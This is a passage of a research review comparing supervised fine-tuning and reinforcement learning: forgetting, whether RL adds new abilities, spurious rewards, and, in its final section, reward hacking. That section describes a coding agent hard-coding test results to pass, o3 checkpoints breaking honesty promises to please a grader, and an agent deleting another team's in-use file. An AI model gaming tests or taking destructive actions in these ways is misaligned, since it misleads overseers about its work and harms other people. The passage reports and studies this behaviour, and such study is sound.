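Shenfeld and colleagues describe Lai and colleagues as attributing RL's lower forgetting to negative examples, the wrong answers that RL makes less likely. The June 2026 version of Lai and colleagues' paper instead attributes it to GRPO skipping problems whose rollouts all get the same score, whereas SFT trains on every problem, including those far beyond the model's ability. Their evidence is indirect. When they removed the problems that the model could not solve before training on each task, average forgetting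 rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If those problems had never produced an update, removing them should have made little difference, so some probably became solvable during training.

Shenfeld and colleagues used the four methods in the earlier grid to test whether negative examples explain why RL causes less forgetting than SFT. On the chemistry task, rejection sampling with fresh samples caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, although it discards wrong answers. SimPO, which uses wrong answers but takes all its text from sources other than the model being trained, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. This is strong evidence that negative examples were not the main cause of the difference on that task.

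Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same on a wider range of tasks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one task at a time and measured the average change on the others, which included mathematics and refusing harmful requests. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the change on the others, in percentage points:

| New task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
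|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2, −27.8 | +17.8, −7.7 | +18.4, −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1, −38.5 | +8.6, +0.1 | +14.6, +0.2 |
| A number game | +25.5, −36.4 | +7.5, +0.8 | +60.4, +0.5 |

The REINFORCE runs used a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, with no baseline, so the model did not train on wrong answers. It learned less than with GRPO but still forgot far less than with SFT. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions.

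Another result from Chen and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the KL explanation. They had the starting model answer the training questions once, kept the correct answers and ran SFT on them. The model still forgot a great deal, even though these answers came from the fully correct distribution closest to the starting model in KL divergence. The likely reason is that repeated training on a fixed set of answers teaches the model those particular answers and so moves it away from the distribution they came from. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. Training data can therefore come from a slightly earlier version of the model and still protect earlier abilities. Chen and colleagues also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

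### How correct demonstrations can cause errors

The experiments suggest that on-policy data reduces forgetting, but they don't explain how learning from correct answers can damage unrelated abilities. Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on the two directions of the KL divergence. Let $\pi^*$ be an ideal policy. SFT on its answers minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, which is large when the model gives too little probability to any answer that $\pi^*$ gives. RL with a KL penalty minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, which is large when the model gives answers that are very unlikely under $\pi^*$. The second objective lets a model concentrate on only some of the good answers, so one might expect RL to cause more forgetting than SFT.

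Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which one bell curve stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. They measured how much of each curve the model covered, from 0 to 1. When the model was a single bell curve, RL forgot slightly more than SFT. For a gain of 0.9 in coverage of the new task, SFT lost 0.64 in coverage of the old knowledge and RL lost 0.70. They then gave the model two bell curves, one of which already matched the old knowledge. SFT now lost 0.12, because it took probability away from the old curve to cover the new task. RL lost almost nothing, because it moved the other curve to cover the new task and left the old one in place. They argue that language models resemble the second case, since they already produce many kinds of answer. This is plausible, but a simulation with two bell curves can't show that it happens in a language model.

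Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, give a more specific mechanism. They study a simple classifier that can express each of two meanings, say yes and no, in several wordings, and that outputs whichever wording scores highest. Suppose the teacher for a new task is always correct but nearly always words "yes" the same way, while varying the wording of "no". SFT trains the classifier to copy this preference, which raises the score of the teacher's usual "yes" wording on prompts like those in the new task. If an old prompt resembles the new ones, and a "no" wording used to score only slightly higher than that "yes" wording, the "yes" can now score highest, so the classifier gets the old prompt wrong even though every demonstration was correct.

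RL rewards all correct wordings equally, so a classifier that starts without a preference among them does not acquire one. Liang and colleagues prove that, in this setting, SFT temporarily makes errors on a previously mastered task, while RL makes none. The SFT errors fade if training continues long enough. In simulations with eight tasks in a row, the gap between SFT and RL disappeared when the teachers had no preferred wording, provided each update averaged over a very large number of prompts. The result is about a linear classifier, but language models start with strong preferences about wording, which RL can strengthen, as the three-answer example showed.

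Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, attribute forgetting in SFT to the mismatch between fixed demonstrations and a changing model. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with SFT, its mathematics accuracy rose from 48.1% to 62.4%, but its accuracy on the school-science test ARC fell from 66.9% to 45.2%. The loss on unseen demonstrations began to rise after about 1,000 of the 5,000 training steps, which Khan and colleagues take as a sign of the growing mismatch. But ARC accuracy had already fallen by 14.6 of the 21.7 points by then, so the rise in loss came too late to account for most of the forgetting.

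### Mixing in the model's own answers

A long-standing remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes some examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses replayed answers generated by the model itself. After each task, the current model answers some of the earlier prompts, and the answers that a scoring rule ranks best are added to the data for ordinary SFT on the next task.

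They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on eight tasks, one after another, with the replayed examples equal to 1% of each new dataset. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.9 points without replay, 4.3 with the original demonstrations and 2.3 with the model's own best answers. Raising the share to 10% reduced the loss to 0.7 points. When they replayed the model's worst answers instead, it forgot more than with the original demonstrations. They attribute the benefit to on-policy data, but the worst answers were on-policy too, so the comparison shows that the answers also have to be good.

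### SFT with smaller steps

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that SFT often causes forgetting because researchers choose its settings only for performance on the new task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use software tools. Its average score on six benchmarks of earlier abilities, 65.0% before training, fell to 54.3% with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 64, but only to 63.5% with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16.

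With the gentler settings, the model kept about 9.3 points more of its earlier abilities but scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, an average of one question in a test of 97. A smaller batch helps because it gives the model more updates in each pass through the data, so the model can still learn the task in small steps.

They also revisited four of the comparisons in *Retaining by Doing*. In the table, "standard SFT" means settings close to those that Chen and colleagues had used, and each cell again gives the change on the new task and then on the others:

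| New task and model | Standard SFT | SFT with smaller steps | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, 8 billion parameters | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Following instructions, 8 billion | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| General knowledge, 1 billion | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Following instructions, 1 billion | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

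In every row, smaller steps prevented most of the forgetting. SFT fully matched GRPO only in the first row. In the second, SFT forgot roughly as little as GRPO but learned less. In the third, GRPO learned more and forgot less. In the fourth, SFT learned more but also forgot more. GRPO had only one group of settings per row, so tuning it as carefully as SFT might have widened its lead.

Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate. It reduced forgetting, but the model learned the new task less well, even with ten passes through the data. They trained the model on its own filtered answers, whereas Joshi and colleagues combined a lower learning rate with a larger model's answers and a smaller batch size. Either difference could explain why Joshi and colleagues got better results.

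Smaller steps don't always let SFT teach a model a new task without loss of earlier abilities. This was hardest on questions from the American bar exam, where the best compromise gained 23.3 points on the new task and lost 9.9 on earlier abilities. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 3 points, SFT gained only 7.3 points, while an on-policy method that learns from the same demonstrations gained 18.5.

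Some of what looks like forgetting may be a reduced ability to write usable answers, as the models apparently kept much of their knowledge. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require free-form writing, such as code or mathematical solutions, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options.

### Does better tuning overturn the earlier result?

The findings of Joshi and colleagues are a strong objection to studies that tried only one or two settings for SFT. They are a weaker objection to RL's Razor, because Shenfeld and colleagues had already searched a similar range:

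| | Shenfeld and colleagues | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| New language tasks | Mathematics, chemistry, tool use | Chemistry, tool use, bar exam |
| SFT learning rates | $1\times10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$ | $0.5\times10^{-5}$ to $10\times10^{-5}$ |
| SFT batch sizes | 16, 32, 64, 128 | 16, 32, 64 |
| Passes through the data | 1 or 2 | 2 |
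| RL learning rates | $1\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ | No RL on these tasks |

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried the gentler settings that worked so well for tool use, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16. Their curves show the best trade-offs from the whole search, so poor settings cannot easily explain why SFT fell behind. RL did not have the benefit of much lower learning rates either, since the ranges for the two methods overlapped.

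The two studies may largely be describing different parts of the same curve relating accuracy on a new task to forgetting. In the chemistry experiment by Joshi and colleagues, SFT gained 34.6 points while losing only 1.4 on earlier abilities. Choosing the settings with the highest chemistry score added 2.2 points but increased the loss by 7.1. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that SFT forgot most as it approached its highest accuracy. Joshi and colleagues show that accepting slightly lower accuracy can avoid most of this forgetting, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL could reach high accuracy without it.

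Differences in model size, the source of the demonstrations or the choice of benchmarks could also explain why the results differ. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun the RL side of the earlier comparison or train on mathematics, where RL's advantage had been largest. They also did not report KL divergence, so it is unknown whether smaller steps help by keeping the model closer to its starting point. They did track the size of the parameter changes, but this did not distinguish runs with severe forgetting from the rest, much as Shenfeld and colleagues had found.

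The practical lesson for developers is to test earlier abilities while choosing training settings, which need not take much computation. Joshi and colleagues found that three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, led to the same choices as their full set of nine. A simple search that tried 4 of the 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size found the best one for chemistry and tool use, and came within 3 points of the best combined score for the bar exam.

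## Does reinforcement learning give a model new abilities?

RL can only reinforce answers that the model produces, so one view is that the base model can already solve every problem that its RL-trained version solves, and RL only makes it do so reliably. The opposing view is that RL builds abilities the base model lacked, as it did in board games, where programs found strong strategies without human examples. If the first view is right, the base model limits what RL can achieve, and further progress depends mainly on better pre-training.

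### What pass@k measures

Most of this debate relies on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%. The chance that it fails a problem $k$ times in a row is $0.98^k$, so its pass@256 is $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or about 99%. Suppose RL then turns it into a model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. The RL model scores 80% at every $k$, so it is far ahead at $k = 1$, but the base model leads from $k = 80$ onward.

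The second model is much better for a user who asks each question once, but the first does better at large values of $k$, which a researcher would use to find out which problems a model can solve at all.

In practice, researchers draw $n$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate the chance that a random choice of $k$ answers includes a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

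With 2 correct answers out of 8, for example, pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 \approx 79\%$.

### Base models that overtake their RL-trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found curves that cross in this way. They compared Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after RL. In mathematics, programming and questions about images, the RL-trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the starting models overtook them at large $k$. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$.

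They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones from the same collection:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
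| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the benefit on new problems, with little loss in pass@256. The last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Pass@256 fell even on the training problems. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) likewise found in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that RL can make answers to the training problems less varied than the base model's.

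The two models also solved almost the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. An RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. The base model gave the RL-trained model's answers fairly high probability, as it would its own typical answers, but Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

In contrast, a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every $k$. A model can therefore learn solutions from a stronger teacher that it would not have found itself, although this teacher had itself been trained with RL, starting from a far larger base model.

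### What pass@k can hide

One objection to pass@k is that a model with hundreds of attempts may guess the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) disagree with Yue and colleagues. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they argue that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning. Still, guessing cannot explain all of the base models' success at large $k$. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. They found sound reasoning for 5 of the base model's 6 problems, excluding an ambiguous one, and for 4 of the RL-trained model's 6. The pass@k curves also crossed in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

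A more serious objection is that a falling pass@256 can conceal real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that pass@256 is insensitive to most of what RL does. Raising a problem's success rate from 0.1% to 1% lifts its pass@256 from 23% to 92%, but raising it from 12.5% to 100% adds almost nothing, because 256 attempts at 12.5% almost always include a success. With eight rollouts per problem, 12.5% is the lowest nonzero success rate that can be observed in training. Most updates are therefore on problems that pass@256 already counts as solved, and these updates can still make the model's answers less varied.

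Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. A decline in the total number of solvable problems therefore does not prove that RL added nothing. When the team updated the model only on problems with no correct rollout among eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

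The first success on a problem also doesn't prove that the ability is new. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. The problems that a base model fails to solve in 256 attempts therefore include many that it could solve with more attempts.

### Longer training, and answers that run out of room

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer RL would change the result. ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, reports that it does. In their experiments, prolonged training on varied tasks enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed even when sampled many times.

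Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, looked for such gains in 20 published RL models, including a successor to the ProRL model. Yang compared each with its starting model on physics and mathematics, using eight answers per problem, and divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

- **Finishing** is the gain from completing more answers before the token limit.
- **Reliability** is the gain from being right more often in the answers a model completes.
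- **Reach** is the gain from problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the corresponding losses.

With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing more answers within the limit. In one group of problems where the RL models finished more often at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68%, compared with 44% for the starting models. The starting models reached 80% when given 64,000 tokens. When the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain was in reliability. For the ProRL successor, all of the gain in physics came from finishing more answers.

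Reach did not exceed 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, and just 3.5% held up after further sampling or a reading of the solutions. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also shows that such wins can be misleading. On eight problems chosen because one method had solved them within 16 attempts, that method's accuracy fell from 9.4% to 3.6% when the researchers drew 256 samples.

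Yang's results make it unlikely that these models gained much new ability in physics or mathematics. However, all 20 started from models that already reasoned at length, so RL may have had less to add. Many of those starting models had learned to reason this way from a stronger model. The tests would also not detect abilities that ProRL's training produced in other subjects.

### Building long solutions from familiar steps

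RL can make a very unlikely solution common without ever sampling it during training. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem about once in 91 million attempts. If RL on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the long problem 12% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but no practical amount of sampling would have produced the complete solution.

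In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed something similar in a setting where they could check every step. They trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used RL to reward it for reducing a long string to the right single letter within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time took too many tokens on the harder problems, but during RL the network learned to combine several rules into one step, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". Before RL, the network solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts at each, whereas after RL it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

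They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose language model, on simplifying logic circuits. At the four levels where step-by-step solutions were too long for the token limit, the model rarely succeeded in 1,024 attempts before RL. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each level within 16 attempts. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied one shortcut that its training had neither demonstrated nor required.

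This is good evidence that RL can build procedures a model did not use before. But the problems were hard because of the token limit. Before RL, the model had already solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fitted within it. With more room it might have solved many of the others too, so RL may have taught it a faster method more than it enlarged the set of problems it could solve. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that the shortcuts did not reliably appear when the pre-training data contained few chains of consecutive reductions, even if it contained just as many single reductions.

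On practical tasks, too, the curves do not always cross. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. After 256 attempts, the RL-trained model had solved 96.3% of the test problems, and the SFT model it started from had solved 85.7%. Of the 300 problems, 33 were solved only by the RL-trained model and one only by the SFT model. The gap was still narrowing at 256 attempts, so more attempts might have narrowed it further. The SFT model's results also do not show what the original base model could do, since SFT may have made the model's answers less varied.

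### How pre-training affects what RL can add

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study pretraining and post-training together. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on example lines of play to consider, and then trained them with GRPO on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move in a puzzle right.

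On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. This helps explain why pass@1 rose throughout while the larger models' pass@16 barely changed. A move that started below 5% was not necessarily new to the model, though. A move with a probability of 4% would still turn up in about half of all sets of 16 samples, but a puzzle that needs several such moves would be far harder to solve by chance.

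Shen and colleagues then fitted the puzzle score $R$ to a formula that covers both stages:

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\left(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the pre-training loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pre-training tokens, $C$ the RL compute and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount. A lower pre-training loss raises the score for a given amount of RL compute. More pre-training tokens also increase $g$, the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds to the score. According to the fit, the best share of total compute to use for RL was about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. The formula applies only before the score levels off. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. Better pre-training therefore makes RL more productive, whether or not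 it also sets a firm limit on what RL can achieve.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests that some skills have to come from pre-training. When a model was still weak after pre-training at retrieving and combining facts from its context, fine-tuning could not add the skill unless it lasted about as long as pre-training. So supervised fine-tuning, like reinforcement learning, needs a capable base model.

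### Problems that the model never solves

When every rollout fails, reinforcement learning has no training signal. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several proposed remedies on a task of finding paths through graphs. If the base model never found a correct path, rewards for intermediate progress, incentives for varied answers and better credit assignment all failed, and only changing the training data helped.

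When success comes, it is often sudden. According to *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026), hard prompts can stay unsolved for many training steps and then quickly become solvable. This is expected because the RL signal is weak while successes are rare.

Several groups have tried to bring about that first success. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 mathematics problems that a model had failed to solve and put a related, simpler subproblem in the prompt. The model then solved 78 of them at least once, with an average accuracy of 46.9%, so it evidently already had most of the ability it needed. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds hints during GRPO when every rollout on a problem fails. Hints that named the relevant concept worked best, and hints that the model wrote itself were also effective.

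A model can also practise on problems generated for it. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a guided form of self-play solved close to 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary RL had failed to solve within 4 million generated answers.

Helping a model during training does not always make it better at solving problems without help. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and supplied the physical setup in five different ways. None produced a demonstrable improvement over plain RL on new problems without the help. The experiment was small, but the result matters because a model that can solve a problem only with a hint has not yet gained the ability to solve it.

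### Why random rewards can raise scores

An experiment from June 2025 gave the sceptics unexpected support. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, some of them useless or misleading. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
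| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability they brought out. But random rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

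Part of the explanation is that this Qwen model often reasons by writing Python code, although it cannot run the code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. But if accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, even a complete switch to code would have raised the score only to 60.9%, an increase about half as large as the one from random rewards.

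The consistent effect of random rewards is also puzzling, because their updates should cancel on average. The revised version of the paper attributes the effect to clipping. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12, but the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore never stops increases in the probability of very likely tokens, but it does limit decreases. Over many updates, the tokens the model already favored become more likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy.

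Other researchers suspect that the test questions were in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random and inverted rewards, and attributes unreliable results in this field to test questions in the pre-training data. The original experiment's results are consistent with this explanation. On AIME 2025, which was released after the models' training cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tries to locate the parts of the network that retrieve memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, which assumes much of what the paper is trying to show.

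Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL papers often report too low a score for the model before training. An RL-trained model should at least beat the score its base model gets with a few worked examples in the prompt. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt sometimes raised its score.

These explanations can all be partly true. Together they make a higher score on a familiar benchmark poor evidence of new ability, especially for Qwen models, which many RL experiments use. But RL with correct rewards may work differently from RL with other rewards, since only correct rewards brought significant gains on OLMo.

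### How much information a reward carries

A pass-or-fail reward can carry at most one bit of information per rollout. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Success rate | Bits per rollout |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.081 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 |

The reward provides the least information when the model nearly always fails, because the result is almost certain in advance. Dwarkesh's *bits per sample*, an essay on RL's efficiency, stresses that RL needs far more compute than supervised learning to produce each sample, and that for most of training each sample also carries far less information.

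Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested the argument in practice. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. In one experiment, the company ran RL on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible add-on for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training the whole model. For supervised learning on large datasets, small add-ons ran out of capacity. By the same count, the rewards in R1-Zero's training contained at most 5.3 million bits, from 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question.

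That is about 0.7 megabytes, far too little to teach a model a large body of facts. RL could still teach new skills, because a useful method can be short to describe, like the shortcut from "bae" to "a", and a few bits can be enough to select it once the model has tried it. The count also covers only the rewards and leaves out the computation the model does to produce each rollout, during which it may work out a new consequence of what it already knows. Conversely, much of the information in a demonstration is about wording that does not affect whether the answer is right. The argument therefore works best as an explanation of why RL takes so much compute and why it is a poor way to teach facts.

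### What AI's solutions to open problems show

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Nobody could have demonstrated those solutions to them, so it is no longer plausible that models trained this way can only reproduce reasoning people have already written down.

It is much harder to say how much of this ability came from RL. The systems combine strong base models, post-training, long reasoning, many parallel attempts and programs that check proofs, often with people choosing the problems and the approach. Yue and colleagues found that base models did best at large values of $k$, and a proof checker makes large $k$ useful in practice because one correct proof among thousands of failures is enough. To isolate RL's contribution, a developer would have to test the same base model without RL, using the same tools and number of attempts. Even if that system could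 find the proof in principle, RL might still make the difference between finding it in days and not finding it within any affordable budget.

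## What goes wrong when a model is trained on reward, and does imitation avoid it?

RL makes high-scoring rollouts more likely, regardless of how the model got the score. If a model finds a way to pass the tests without solving the task, training reinforces that too. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the developer meant the reward to measure. SFT never searches for higher scores, but experiments since 2025 show that training a model to copy a narrow fault can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways.

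### How an exploit spreads

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that counts the days between two dates, and the verifier runs three tests. Seven of eight rollouts attempt a repair and fail. The eighth adds three lines that return the expected numbers for only the three tested pairs of dates. It passes and earns the same reward as a real repair would, so GRPO gives every token in it an advantage of +2.65 and every token in the failed attempts −0.38.

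How fast such an exploit spreads depends on how much more often it succeeds than honest work. Biologists describe the spread of inherited traits with the Price equation, which *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives in this form:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{1}{\bar w}\,\text{Cov}(w, z) + \frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]$$

In RL, $z$ is 1 for a rollout that uses the exploit and 0 otherwise, so $\bar z$ is the exploit's share of all rollouts. The weight $w$ is how strongly training reinforces a rollout, and $\bar w$ is its average. The covariance is positive when rollouts with the exploit get more reward on average than the rest. The second term covers changes that do not come from selection.

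Suppose the exploit appears in 10% of rollouts and passes 90% of the time, while honest attempts pass 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.36 and the covariance is 0.054. If training refits the model exactly to the rewarded rollouts, the second term is zero and the exploit's share rises by $0.054/0.36 = 0.15$, to 25%. The next three rounds bring it to 50%, 75% and 90%. A real gradient step moves the share in the same direction, but by much less than one of these rounds. If honest attempts also passed 90% of the time, the covariance would be zero and the exploit would not spread. Reward hacking is therefore most likely on tasks that the model cannot yet do properly.

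SFT has no such feedback. If 2% of the demonstrations hard-code the expected results, a model that imitates them perfectly does so 2% of the time, whether or not this would earn more reward. The model doesn't write its own programs during SFT, so it can't discover a new exploit then. But developers usually run RL after SFT, and at the pass rates above, five rounds would raise that 2% to 83%.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

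Hard-coding test results works for one kind of task. A reward-seeking model has learned a more general strategy of working out what the grader probably rewards and doing that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL on language models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

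A toy calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, and each update that rewards an approach makes it 1% more common relative to approaches that fail. A trick that works in only one environment starts at 1% of rollouts there. Reward-seeking works everywhere but starts at 0.01%. If all the updates come from one environment, both approaches grow about 21,000-fold relative to failures, and the trick ends up in 98.5% of rollouts because it started out 100 times more common. If 100 environments share the updates equally, each with its own trick, each trick gains from only ten updates while reward-seeking gains from all 1,000, so reward-seeking ends up in about 68% of rollouts.

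*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out much rarer and still dominate after training, provided the training is varied enough. Developers usually vary the tasks to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks, so this remedy could also encourage reward-seeking. However, the argument applies to any strategy that works in most environments, including reading the instructions carefully and checking one's work, so variety need not favour reward-seeking over honest general skills.

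### Measuring reward-seeking during one training run

When a grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that follows the developer's intentions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took checkpoints from a run in which OpenAI trained its o3 model with RL for capabilities, without safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

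A capable model may recognise a test and act on what it thinks the testers want, so the researchers did not simply state the preferences in the prompt. They also needed two parties with opposite preferences, because in preliminary trials with only one, models often assumed that the others wanted the same thing.

One test made the model choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise:

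| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Other tests used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents gave conflicting preferences for two other parties, the results changed comparatively little during the run, which suggests that later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to any new document. The method also correctly identified the favored party in models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please a particular one.

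In a separate experiment on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average. In a version trained to hack rewards, the shift was 86 points. Together, these results are good evidence that RL can increase reward-seeking. But the trend during RL comes from a single run without the safety training that released models get, and its strength varied between tasks.

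### How often finished models cheat

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that one agent did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using.

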